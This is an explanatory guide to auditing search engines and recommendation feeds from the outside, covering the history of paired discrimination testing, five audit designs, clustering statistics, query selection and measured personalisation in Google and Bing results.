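# Auditing search and recommendation systems from the user's side

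## What an audit from the user's side is

An algorithm audit is a planned test in which the auditor varies a computer system's inputs, records its outputs, and draws conclusions about how it behaves. An audit from the user's side applies this method to services that the auditor doesn't own and can't look inside. These include search engines such as Google, the AI tools that now answer questions alongside them, and the recommendation feeds of YouTube, TikTok or Facebook. The auditor either acts as a user or works with real users who agree to record what appears on their screens. Academics, journalists, campaign groups and regulators all do this work.

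How search and recommendation systems rank items affects what people read and watch, but it is hard to study after the fact. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) points out that the rankings change often and without notice, and that no record remains of what people saw. Anyone outside the company who wants a record has to make their own.

### How a ranked list comes about

Suppose a parent types "toddler fever when to worry" into a search engine. The engine's operator has already used programs that follow links from page to page and file each page in an index, much like the index of a book. The engine picks out the pages in that index that seem relevant to toddlers and fever. A ranking program then scores each of these pages on how closely its text matches the query and on signs of quality, such as how many other sites link to it. The highest-scoring pages fill the first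 screen, together with any adverts and often an AI overview, an answer that a language model writes and the engine shows above the links or in place of them.

The engine may then personalise the scores using data its operator holds about the user, such as their location, language, and past searches and clicks. A parent in Leeds may get a local clinic that a parent in Ohio does not, even though both typed the same words.

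A recommendation feed has no query, so it relies on the user's history instead. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the steps. The platform gathers the posts it could show, calculates how likely the user is to engage with each one, and puts the most likely first. Companies define engagement differently. Facebook uses a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube uses the time it expects the user to spend watching. Companies rank by engagement because they get immediate feedback on it from every post, whereas no one can measure how a single post affects a user's loyalty or well-being years later. The choice of measure also affects what people upload. YouTube ranked by clicks until 2012, and changed the measure after uploaders responded with lurid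 thumbnails.

If our parent opens a video app and watches a clip about the dangers of fever medicine to the end, the app uses that completed view to calculate what to show next. Personalisation supplies most of the list in a feed, whereas in search it adjusts a list that the query has already narrowed. Narayanan concludes that a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends. Platforms do combine predicted engagement with posts from accounts the user follows and posts that friends share, but the order still matters a good deal, because Instagram says its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016.

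### What the auditor can and cannot touch

The auditor has black-box access, which means they can give the system inputs and see its outputs, but can't see its code, model or logs. A probe is one planned input, which may be as small as the fever query or as long as a scripted hour of video watching. Its results are evidence of exposure, meaning what the service showed a user, as distinct from what the user clicked, watched or believed. The parent's exposure was the ten links on her screen, regardless of which one she opened or what she remembered of it the next morning.

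An external auditor tests a system they do not run. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes external auditors by their financial and contractual ties, and specifies that they have no contractual relationship with the company they test. They choose their own questions, but they struggle to get data and the company may retaliate. Black-box methods can be a first step towards fuller evidence, and *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) says they are the only option in most cases.

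People use the word "audit" loosely. The DRCF, a joint body of Britain's digital regulators, uses "algorithmic auditing" for everything from checking governance paperwork to inspecting a system's inner workings. Several other kinds of test could be mistaken for a user-side audit.

An offline benchmark runs a model on a fixed set of questions with agreed answers and reports a score. The score can show whether a language model knows basic paediatrics, but not what the parent received, because her screen also depended on the index, the ranking, the adverts and her location. An audit's finding also appears only in aggregate, whereas a test suite gives a pass or fail for each case, as Metaxa and colleagues note. One bad page in one list of results therefore proves very little.

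A company's internal test is usually an A/B test, in which engineers randomly assign users to one of two versions of the service and compare what the two groups do. The test measures how users respond, normally so that the company can pick the version that does better on a measure it has chosen. Outsiders cannot run this test because they cannot switch versions or read the logs.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to undergo compliance audits by what Article 37 calls independent auditors. Birhane and colleagues nonetheless class these firms as internal auditors because they work under contract to the platform, and the audited company often selects and pays auditors of this kind. The contract may give them access to the platform, but it also determines what they check.

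### From housing tests to search engines

The method is older than the web. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination, which federal law did not yet forbid. According to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021), information was the groups' main means of influence, and some went back to the businesses they had tested to discuss the results. This work led to the paired test, in which two people, one white and one Black, ask the same agent about the same kind of home, and each separately records how the agent treated them.

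*What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) describes the established procedure. Researchers select testers without unusual traits, train them, and draw a random sample of advertised homes. For each home, they match two testers and assign them incomes that qualify both for it. The testers contact the agent separately, usually in random order, and then fill in their forms without talking to each other. If everything but race is equal, a difference in treatment comes from discrimination or chance.

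In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran paired tests nationwide. HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) reports that about 300 white and 300 Black testers shopped for homes in matched pairs. They completed 3,264 tests in 40 metropolitan areas and found widespread discrimination, according to *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015).

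Chance was a serious problem. Another customer may rent the flat between the two visits, or an agent in a hurry may show the later visitor fewer homes. The simplest statistic, the share of tests in which the white tester did better, therefore overstates discrimination. Most researchers prefer to subtract the share in which the minority tester did better. On that measure, the 2012 national study found a gap of 9 percentage points between white and Black homebuyers in who was shown more houses. HUD's 2000 study had sent a few agents a third tester, of the same race as one of the other two, to see how much treatment varied between testers of the same race. Turner and James report that the results suggested most of the cases favouring minority testers were random. Auditors of search engines face the same problem, since two identical queries can return different lists.

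Sending out testers is expensive, and no two are quite alike, so researchers increasingly turned to correspondence tests, in which invented applicants write in and only the name changes. In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés in response to job advertisements. Applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Assigning names at random removes the differences between testers, but a callback is only one step towards a job. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 hiring audits, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

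The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney applied the résumé idea to search. In 2012 she looked up her own name on Google and saw an advert suggesting that she had an arrest record, which she did not. A search for a white colleague's name showed a neutral advert from the same company. She then collected the adverts for more than 2,000 real people's names and found that they were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest when the name was typically Black. She could not establish why from outside the system. Advertisers might have targeted the names on purpose, or Google's software might have learned that searchers clicked more often on the arrest wording when the name sounded Black. Metaxa and colleagues, who describe the case, leave both explanations open.

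A year later Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed such tests as a general research programme for internet platforms. (Metaxa and colleagues, including Sandvig, later reused the title.) The 2014 paper opens with a case from before the web, American Airlines' reservation system SABRE, which listed flights from many airlines. Staff noticed that travel agents tended to pick whichever flight came first, and the company adjusted the ordering to favour its own flights. Its president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that favouring its own flights was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria on request.

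Sandvig and colleagues use a health example to show that a search engine can cause harm that no individual searcher has reason to notice. In 2010, the researcher Benjamin Edelman found that Google put its own Google Health service first for health-related keywords. This harmed competing sites, though a worried parent might have been content with the page. Edelman could detect this fixed rule with individual searches, but subtler patterns need systematic testing, particularly where results differ from person to person.

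Sandvig and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with housing has limits. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of them important individually. In search, one firm may hold nearly the whole market in a country, so an audit is in effect an investigation of that firm. The researchers therefore expected organised corporate opposition.

### Four kinds of problem

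In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits of systems in public use and sorted each by the main fault its auditors looked for.

Distortion was the most common problem, with 29 studies. A system distorts when it presents media in a way that misrepresents or obscures an underlying reality, for example by favouring one political side or ranking false health claims highly. Another 21 studies dealt with discrimination, where a system treats or affects people differently because of characteristics such as race, age, gender, location or income. In one of these, accounts that imitated white users saw more housing adverts, while accounts that imitated African Americans saw more adverts for predatory rent-to-own schemes. Seven studies dealt with misjudgement, where a system makes a wrong prediction or classification, such as recording the wrong employment status for a user it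 shows adverts to. The remaining five looked at exploitation, which is the improper use of other people's content or of sensitive personal information. An answer box that reproduced a clinic's fever advice without credit would be an example.

Findings about distortion are harder to interpret than findings about discrimination, because the auditor needs an outside baseline rather than a comparison between the treatment of two groups. Several of the audits in Bandy's review found that Google's news results leaned slightly left. One of those also found that the ranking itself moved the average slightly to the right, and a further study found virtually no difference between searches for Democrats and for Republicans. These results need not contradict each other, because the studies measured lean against different baselines.

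The boundaries between the categories are not sharp either. When a second reader applied Bandy's scheme to 12 of the papers, agreement was only moderate (0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give). Agreement was perfect on another dozen after Bandy revised the scheme. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) still used the categories in *WEIRD Audits?*, a review of 176 platform audits, and found that the audits focused heavily on a few platforms, the United States and English. The same ranking program ranks different pages in another language, so a finding about English fever queries may not hold for Turkish ones.

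### The user's part

Bandy left out nine papers because they studied how people experience a system and did not test the system itself. Most of the field makes the same distinction. In their 2021 guide, Metaxa and colleagues wrote that studying the user is neither necessary nor sufficient for an audit, and that auditors mostly rely on theory to infer what the outputs mean for people.

In *Sociotechnical Audits* (2023), Lam, Pandit and colleagues argued that such an audit of the system alone cannot capture how people interpret what they see, how it changes their beliefs and behaviour, or how the system then responds to that changed behaviour. (Danaë Metaxa is an author of both works.) They therefore defined a sociotechnical audit as having two parts. The algorithm audit changes the inputs to the system and observes its outputs. The user audit changes the inputs to the user, for instance by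 showing different results, and observes the effect on the person. They tried the method on online advertising by swapping adverts between pairs of consenting participants.

The fever search shows why both parts matter. The operator's software decided which pages came first and whether an AI overview appeared above them. The parent chose the words, and the engine would have had a different set of pages to rank if she had typed "is fever medicine dangerous". She also decided whether to open the third link or stop at the first, and whether to ring a doctor whatever the results. Whether the results lead to harm depends partly on her, since she might misread a dose on a sound page or ignore a poor one. Her clicks may also become part of the history that shapes her next results. An auditor who sends one fixed query from a clean browser will accurately record what the engine does but learn nothing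 about how the parent searches or what she does with the results.

Not every audit needs a user half. Lam and colleagues accept that auditors sometimes leave real people out to gain experimental control, and that some outputs are serious enough by themselves. If a platform lets landlords exclude people by race from seeing a housing advert, the case against the platform does not depend on how anyone reacted to the advert. Sometimes auditors cannot test the user half. Journalists who audited a risk score used in American bail and sentencing decisions could not have asked judges to rule on real defendants with a different algorithm each time, and no auditor could ethically show bad fever advice to worried parents to see how many would follow it.

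## Framing the question and choosing a design

The worry that "the feed harms teenagers" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify which teenagers, which feed, what the feed does to them, or compared with what. To make it testable, the auditor has to name the user, the input that varies, the comparison, the outcome, and the standard for judging a result good or bad.

Suppose the auditor suspects that TikTok's main feed, For You, pushes self-harm videos at unhappy young people. They could open new accounts in Germany, all with a stated age of 18. On half the accounts, they linger on videos about sadness, and on the other half they scroll past every video at the same pace. After ten hours, they compare the share of self-harm videos in the two groups' feeds. The user is an 18-year-old newcomer to TikTok in Germany, the input is lingering on sad videos, the comparison is with accounts where the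 auditor doesn't linger, and the outcome is the share of self-harm videos.

The standard is harder to settle. If the lingering accounts get 6% and the others 1%, the feed responds to lingering, but someone still has to argue that 6% is too much. The auditor might appeal to the law, to TikTok's own rules, or to a threshold agreed beforehand with clinicians. Sandvig and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that financial auditors could compare a company against agreed standards of practice, and that nothing similar existed for algorithms.

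In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) say that any causal measure needs an intervention, an outcome, and a rule that turns the outcome into a number. In the TikTok test above, the intervention is the account's behaviour and the outcome is its feed. The test covers only the system half of a sociotechnical audit, because a synthetic account can't show whether the feed worsens a person's mood. A simple average, such as how varied the recommended videos are, isn't a causal measure, because it involves no intervention.

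### The risk-scenario process

The DSA requires very large platforms to assess "systemic risks", such as harm to mental well-being, but gives little guidance on how to test for them. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), written for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, proposed a four-step process for breaking such a risk into measurable pieces. The process is meant for platforms' own staff and hired auditors as well as outsiders.

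An audit starts with planning, when the auditor picks one platform and finds out what the company optimises for, who uses the service, and which of its products make recommendations. TikTok has separate recommenders for the For You feed, the Following page and search suggestions, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. The auditor also brings in users, representatives of affected groups, and researchers who know the risk being audited. Platform staff know the system best, but including them may compromise an outside audit's independence.

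In *Community-led AI Audits*, Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, who work with the auditing organisation Eticas, have the affected community help choose the system and write the questions. They argue that without this help, auditors test only the hypotheses that occur to them. The affected people may not use the system themselves. Job applicants, for example, bear the consequences of CV-screening software that a personnel officer uses.

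In the second step, the team writes scenarios that each specify the affected party, its characteristics, the harm, the platform's involvement, and the wider effect on society. Meßmer and Degeling built their main example from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of TikTok. In it, a user in their early twenties who is in a personal crisis sees an excessive number of self-harm videos because of the For You recommender, which may worsen a general mental health crisis among young adults. The same systemic risk also produces quite different scenarios, such as one in which activists find that the platform has quietly hidden their supportive videos about mental illness.

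Teams usually end up with more scenarios than they can test. Risk assessors often rank risks by multiplying probability by severity, but Meßmer and Degeling think nobody can objectively estimate the probability of such harms, and that putting a number on damage to someone's self-esteem is close to cynical. They instead sort scenarios into high and normal priority by how many people the harm affects, whether anyone can reverse or remedy it, and what the platform already does about it. They give high priority to the scenario of a young adult swallowing a poisonous sham medicine that the feed promoted, even if this happens to few people. Adverts that make users insecure about their bodies get normal priority because other media carry them too. The second judgement is questionable, since a feed may deliver far more of these adverts than a magazine does.

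The third step is measurement. The team lists possible tests and ranks them by difficulty and by how much of the scenario they can detect. For the self-harm scenario, Meßmer and Degeling consider scraping TikTok's search results for self-harm terms over 30 days, which would show how much of this material exists. They also consider synthetic accounts aged 18 to 25 that scroll for an hour a day and pause on videos about depression, which would show how fast the feed adapts. A survey of 1,000 users would give some idea of the harm people experience. They suggest that the scrape and the survey together might be enough. That seems too optimistic for an outside auditor, because the recommender causes the harm in this scenario, and only the synthetic accounts would show how the recommender behaves.

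The last step is to compare the results with the scenario and write a report that lets others repeat the audit. Even a well-documented audit can give misleading results when repeated. If TikTok responds to the first audit by banning certain hashtags, an auditor who counts those hashtags again will record an improvement, even if users have moved to new ones.

### Five designs

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs, which still cover most of the field.

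In a code audit, the researcher obtains the algorithm and examines it. This can expose flaws in how the program handles its inputs. The main difficulty is getting access, since companies treat ranking code as a trade secret, and publishing it could help spammers. Even Reddit, which had made its code public, withheld the part that protects its voting system from bots. The typical error is to assume that reading the code is enough to tell how the system behaves. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what Reddit's published ranking code did, and some eventually ran data through it to find out. Urman and colleagues found only one code audit, of open-source news apps, among the 176 studies they reviewed.

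In a noninvasive user audit, the researcher asks people what they saw, or has them share their searches and results, without interacting with the platform. This can show what real people with years of history on the platform receive. But it is hard to recruit a sample that varies enough in, say, race and income, and people may not want to share medical or financial searches. Memory is also unreliable. Survey researchers have found error rates as high as 50% when they checked self-reports against measured behaviour. Software that records the screen removes the reliance on memory, but it doesn't establish why results differ. If poorer users get worse results, the cause could be the ranking, their phones, their locations or the words they type.

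In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform many requests and saves the responses, without imitating a user. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix. Scraping works best for material that is the same for everybody. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) describes an audit that queried Reddit's r/popular feed for 11 months and needed no synthetic accounts, because that feed is available to everyone. Scraping is cheap, but it often breaks a platform's terms of service. The typical mistake is to assume that a logged-in person would see the same impersonal results. Urman and colleagues counted 87 studies that scraped without personalisation, more than for any other method.

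Synthetic accounts give the auditor the most control, because a program can match two accounts far more closely than researchers could match two housing testers. Auditors can also give the accounts traits that people may not want to discuss, such as HIV status. The number of accounts varies widely. Meßmer and Degeling cite a YouTube audit that used 100,000, while *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) mentions an audit on X during the 2024 US election that used 120.

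Audits that use personas mainly require labour. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that repeating earlier studies took roughly nine person-months. The typical error is a persona that doesn't behave like a person, or that the platform recognises as fake. The platform may also fail to register what the account does. After the TikTok audit, the researchers examined account data obtained under EU privacy law and found that the recommender may have ignored explicit actions in some of their tests. If liking videos seems to change nothing in an audit, the reason may be that the platform didn't count the test account's likes.

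In a collaborative audit, the auditor gives the same kind of instructions to people, who may be paid or volunteers. An auditor might pay people in twenty countries to run one search and save the page. Sandvig and colleagues thought this was the most promising design, partly because they expected American law to treat a hired person more leniently than a program doing the same thing. The auditor has to coordinate the testers and pay those who aren't volunteers. Errors typically arise because the testers' accounts and histories differ in more ways than the one under study.

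The name "crowdsourced audit" can mislead because it is used for two different designs. Sandvig and colleagues use it for audits in which testers follow instructions, whereas Meßmer and Degeling use it for audits in which users donate records of what the platform showed them. Anyone judging a "crowdsourced" audit should check which the participants did.

| Question | Design | Main cost | Typical error |
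|---|---|---|---|
| How does the program handle its inputs? | Code audit | Getting the code | Inferring behaviour without the data |
| What do different groups see in ordinary use? | Noninvasive user audit | Recruiting a varied sample | Blaming the platform for differences between users |
| What does the service show everybody, and how does it change? | Scraping audit | Maintaining the software; legal risk | Treating impersonal results as personal ones |
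| Does one trait or action change what the service shows? | Synthetic accounts | Months of labour | Unrealistic personas; actions that don't register |
| Do people in different places get different results for the same task? | Collaborative audit | Wages and coordination | Testers who differ in other ways |

### Counting accounts, not videos

Suppose an auditor runs 20 synthetic accounts and each one sees 250 videos. The resulting 5,000 videos are not independent pieces of evidence. An account that has lingered on a few football clips gets more football, so its hundredth video adds little to what the first fifty showed.

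Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of all the variation in the outcome that comes from differences between accounts. When ρ is 0, two videos from the same account are no more alike than two from different accounts. The design effect is the factor by which the clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. With m videos per account, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

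If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.05 = 13.45. Dividing 5,000 by 13.45 gives about 372, so the 5,000 videos carry as much information as 372 independent ones.

Having each account watch 500 videos raises the effective sample size only from 372 to 385, and 20 accounts can never exceed 400 at this correlation. Adding accounts helps much more. If 40 accounts see 125 videos each, the total is still 5,000 videos, but they are equivalent to 694 independent ones.

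*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to trials that assign whole classes of students, uses the same formula for planning. The researcher calculates how many independent observations the study needs, multiplies that number by the design effect, and then finds how many groups are required. An auditor who needs 1,000 independent videos would have to collect 13,450, which takes 54 accounts.

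The value of ρ has to come from a pilot, which can also measure the noise floor. According to the guide, most values in practice lie between 0.00 and 0.20, but the value for a personalised feed could well be higher. At 0.20, the original 5,000 videos provide only as much information as 98 independent ones. Even tiny correlations matter when each group is large. In an example from *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 with 1,000 observations per group more than triples the standard error.

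The account is usually the right unit of analysis because the auditor varies the input by account, such as whether it lingers on an item. In a search audit without accounts, the unit is the query, and ten links on one page count as one observation.

Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, show how badly the wrong unit of analysis can mislead. To find out whether TikTok hides one side of a political dispute, they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour for most of April 2026. When they treated each hourly reading as independent, the gap in reach between the pro-Israel and pro-Palestine accounts that posted the videos looked overwhelming, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the sides don't differ.) When they used one figure per account, with 13 accounts on one side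 and 12 on the other, the p-value was 0.81.

They then shuffled the political labels among the accounts, which removed any real effect. The test on hourly readings still showed a significant difference 95% of the time. The account-level test showed one 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

Using the right unit leaves an auditor with a small sample, which can miss real effects. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every account on one side outperforms every account on the other, Ibrahim and Girmay could rule out only gaps larger than about 0.5. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that when AI models are repeatedly asked about brands, a test with five runs in each of two conditions has only a 15% to 23% chance of detecting even a large difference, so a null result is almost no evidence that the conditions are the same.

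### Country and language

Urman and colleagues found a large skew towards the United States and English. Of the 176 audits they reviewed, published up to the end of 2024, 100 included the US and 24 included Germany, the next most common country. English was the language of 132 studies, German of 15 and Mandarin of 5. None covered Hindi, which has 609 million speakers. The researchers' location explains only part of this skew, since researchers at Swiss institutions co-wrote 15 of the papers but none of the audits focused on Switzerland. The review covers only papers written in English, but the reviewers also searched in six other languages and found no empirical audits.

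Results don't carry over easily from one country to another, because political categories and the material available to rank both differ. Evidence that a feed favours the right over the left in the US is of little use for understanding feeds in a country with one party or seven. Similarly, 11 of the 17 audits that examined race covered only the US, and five of the 17 divided people into only two racial groups.

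Language can also distort a comparison within a single audit. In Ibrahim and Girmay's data, the pro-Palestine accounts posted mostly in Arabic and the pro-Israel accounts almost never did, so language could have caused a gap between the two sides. An auditor should therefore hold country and language constant unless one of them is the input under test. An audit in several languages also needs people to check the labelling in each, since software that classifies posts is often less reliable outside English.

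### What to fix in writing first

Ibrahim and Girmay ran 24 versions of their analysis, each of which a reasonable researcher could defend. Nineteen gave a significant result, and they didn't all point in the same direction. An auditor who chooses among such versions after seeing the data can arrive at a striking finding without any intent to deceive. Writing the choices down beforehand, and ideally lodging them with a public registry, prevents this. For the self-harm audit, the plan would include:

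- the claim in full, with the share of self-harm videos that will count as excessive
- each persona's age, country, language and device, and exactly what it does in a session
- the number of accounts, the unit of analysis, and the smallest difference the audit could reliably detect
- the definition of a self-harm video, with borderline examples for the people doing the labelling
- the start and end dates, and what happens to the data from accounts that TikTok blocks halfway through
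- the main statistical test, any secondary tests, and the correction for running several

Auditors usually have to change their plans once they start working with a live platform, so they should log every departure from the plan and publish the log with the results. Ibrahim and Girmay split their collection period in advance, using 3 to 15 April to look for patterns and 16 to 28 April to check whether those patterns appeared again.

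## Probing a search engine with planned queries

The written plan for a search audit has to include the full list of queries, because two auditors with different lists can reach different findings about the same engine.

### Where the queries come from

The engine's own logs would be the best source of queries, but most researchers can't get them. Public lists of real searches are the nearest substitute. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) took 110 of its 120 queries from Google's annual list of popular searches and the other ten from popular topics on the health site WebMD. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) took 5,000 from ORCAS, a published collection of real users' queries. The results for popular queries affect many people, but a general list may contain very few queries on the subject of the audit.

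Auditors can also collect the engine's suggestions, which reflect what other people have typed. *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines During Political Elections* (Mustafaraj, Lurie and Devine, 2020) reports Google's "related searches" for 185 women running for Congress or governor in 2018 and for 215 Senate challengers. "Polls" came up for 55% of the women and 19% of the challengers, and "husband" came up for 26% of the women. An auditor with only the candidates' names would probably not have thought to test either word. However, Google removes suggestions it considers harmful and doesn't publish how many people typed each one.

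A survey avoids the filtering. Mustafaraj and colleagues asked American voters what they had searched for, or would search for, before the 2018 midterm elections. The 392 eligible respondents supplied 2,526 phrases, averaging 3.2 words each, and 84% appeared only once. The sample wasn't representative, and people may word a query differently in a questionnaire than in a search box.

An auditor can test whether a particular word matters by writing matched pairs of queries, such as "is fever medicine safe" and "is fever medicine dangerous". Some pairs come with a rule for how the two lists of results should relate, called a metamorphic relation. Edits that don't affect meaning can also change the output. When Mustafaraj and colleagues typed "who is running" and "who's running", all but one of Google's suggested completions differed. The audit therefore needs some pairs that differ only cosmetically,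 to measure how much the output changes when the meaning stays the same.

### How the wording can produce the finding

Mustafaraj and colleagues compared their voters' phrases with 495 partisan phrases that an earlier audit had extracted from politicians' speeches. Only seven appeared in both sets. The speeches went back ten years, which may explain some of the mismatch, but voters clearly have their own loaded vocabulary. The researchers classed 31% of the voters' phrases as biased, and 69% of the voters wrote at least one. (Their definition was broad enough to include "will Beto win" as well as "immigration based crime".)

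Most election audits have used candidates' names, which are also a poor match for what voters type. Only 391 of the phrases mentioned a candidate, and half of those added other words, as in "Bredeson stance on healthcare". More often, voters asked about candidates they couldn't yet name. Earlier audits had found official websites at the top of the results for candidates' names, but those findings don't show what Google returns for other election queries. A week after the 2016 presidential election, a journalist searched for "final vote count 2016", and the top result was a conspiracy blog that falsely claimed Donald Trump had won the popular vote.

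The political slant of a query can also affect the measured slant of the results. Before the 2024 US election, Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, ran three sets of queries on Google and Bing: neutral ones such as "elections united states", Republican ones such as "elections donald trump", and Democratic ones such as "elections kamala harris". In the monthly runs on Bing, they estimated that 61.2% of news sources leaned left for Democratic queries and 52.5% for Republican ones. In Google's ordinary results, Democratic wording raised the share of left-leaning sources in the monthly runs but not in the daily runs closer to the election.

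Loaded wording in a query doesn't always skew the results. *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) describes research by Trielli and Diakopoulos in which people of different ideologies used different queries but still got highly similar results.

Researchers disagree about how far people's politics shape their queries. Van Hoof, Meppelink and colleagues argued in *Searching differently?* (2022) that people's search terms reflect how they frame an issue. *Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* (2024) cites earlier work in which queries revealed the searcher's political beliefs. But in *Google, how should I vote?* (2026), Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Swiss citizens before a vote on retirement policy and found no direct evidence that people worded their queries to favour information they would agree with. An auditor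 who makes up "left-wing" and "right-wing" queries may therefore be testing searches that hardly anyone makes. It is safer to collect wording from supporters of each side and to report the result for each query as well as the average.

### Running the queries

Two people who send the same query at the same moment can get different lists even if the engine knows nothing about either of them. Hannák and colleagues name several causes. The operator constantly updates the index, its data centres may hold slightly different copies, and it runs A/B tests on some of its users. The engine also estimates each user's location from their internet address. A controlled run keeps as many of these things constant as possible and measures the rest:

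1. Open a fresh browser for each query, with no cookies or history, and close it afterwards.
2. Set the browser's language, and route its traffic through an address in the chosen place.
3. Send the same query from every browser at the same moment.
4. Include at least one pair of twin probes, meaning two browsers with identical settings.
5. Save the whole page, including adverts, news boxes and any AI overview, with the position of each item.
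6. Wait before sending the next query.
7. Repeat the run on other days.

The auditor should check that the engine has placed the browser in the intended location. Hannák and colleagues rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia and found that Google was sending nine of them British results, probably because its location records were wrong. The researchers stopped using those nine machines.

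The wait prevents carry-over, in which one query changes the results of the next. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters", Google added results about the chain's Hawaiian shops. To measure how long carry-over lasts, they searched for "test" and then "touring" in one browser, and only for "touring" in another. When the search for "touring" came less than ten minutes after "test", the two browsers' lists for "touring" shared seven results out of ten on average, because Google had added pages about Turing tests. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the researchers waited 11 minutes between queries. Bing and DuckDuckGo showed no carry-over.

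Those measurements date from 2012. More recent audits rely mainly on the fresh browser. Makhortykh and colleagues closed the browser and cleared its cookies after every query. An engine could still connect two queries from the same internet address, so the two-browser test is worth repeating before a new audit.

Auditors use twin probes, which are identical to each other, to account for causes of variation they can't remove. To test whether gender affects search results, Hannák and colleagues set up one male account, one female, one "other", and a second female account identical to the first. Any difference between the two female accounts' results had to be noise. Large audits use more than two copies. For example, Makhortykh and colleagues sent each query from 20 browsers per location.

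### Comparing two lists

The Jaccard coefficient is the simplest measure of how much two result lists overlap. It is the number of results the lists share divided by the number of distinct results across both. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether reading right-wing news sites changes a person's search results. Twin browsers with no history each get ten results and share nine of them. The two lists contain 11 distinct results, so the score is 9/11 = 0.82. A third browser, which has visited the news sites, shares eight results with one of the twins, for a score of 8/12 = 0.67.

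One result in ten differed even between the twins, so only the gap between 0.82 and 0.67 can count as an effect of the browsing history. Without the twins, the auditor might conclude that the history had replaced two results in ten. The auditor needs the average gap over many queries, because the twins might share only eight results next time.

The Jaccard coefficient ignores order. Hannák and colleagues added Kendall's tau, which measures how far two lists put the same items in the same order. Many later audits use rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to agreement near the top:

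RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …)

A₁ is 1 if the two lists have the same first result and 0 if they don't. A₂ is the share of the top two results that the lists have in common, A₃ the share of the top three, and so on. The auditor chooses p, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that a reader who has looked at one result goes on to the next. A lower p gives the top results more weight. Grossman and colleagues used 0.9, which gives the first ten ranks about 86% of the weight. Results pages usually stop at around ten, so the score is usually calculated as if agreement further down stayed at the level reached at the last rank.

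If two lists of ten results differ only in the tenth result, their rank-biased overlap (RBO) is 0.96, but if they differ only in the first, it is 0.73. The Jaccard coefficient is 0.82 in both cases.

Both measures show how much two lists differ, but not what is in them. To describe the content of a list, an auditor can calculate what share of it belongs to some category, weighting each result by its position:

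weighted share = (sum of 1/rank for results in the category) ÷ (sum of 1/rank for all results)

Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025), in *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, used this formula to measure how prominent news media were in searches for each of the 5,883 candidates in Switzerland's 2023 federal elections. If a candidate's top three results are a news article, a government page and another news article, news has a plain share of 67% and a weighted share of 73%. If the government page moves to first place, the plain share stays at 67% but the weighted share falls to 45%. Counting the first result ten times as heavily as the tenth is an assumption about attention, and only an audit with real users can show which results they click.

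### How much search engines personalise

Hannák and colleagues first published their method in 2013, and the 2017 version added Bing and DuckDuckGo. They paid 200 Google users $2 each to let a web page run 80 searches from their logged-in browsers. Two new accounts sent each query at the same time as the user's browser. Averaged over all ranks, the user's result differed from a new account's 11.7 percentage points more often than the two new accounts' results differed from each other. For 100 Bing users, the figure was 15.8 points. Results near the top of the page varied less than those near the bottom.

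The searches that Google personalised most included the shop names "gap" and "home depot", for which users got branches in different places. To isolate the causes, the researchers created synthetic accounts that each differed in one feature and ran all 120 queries daily for 30 days. Only location and being logged in had a measurable effect, with no detectable difference from age, gender, browser or search history. Google's results for different US states had an average Jaccard coefficient of 0.91. Some accounts ran 24 news searches a day and always clicked on the same assigned news site, but the site didn't move up their results. Most people have much more than a month of click history, so slower effects remain possible.

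Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Gatekeeping*, did find that browsing history affected search results. They searched Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York, using queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict and everyday ones such as "how to tie a tie". Some browsers first visited 20 news pages, while others ran alongside them with no history. Results for the conflict queries varied more than those for the everyday ones. Browsing history changed results more on Google and DuckDuckGo, which don't say they use it for search, than on Yahoo, which says it does. This part of the audit used only ten queries, so it needs repeating with a longer list.

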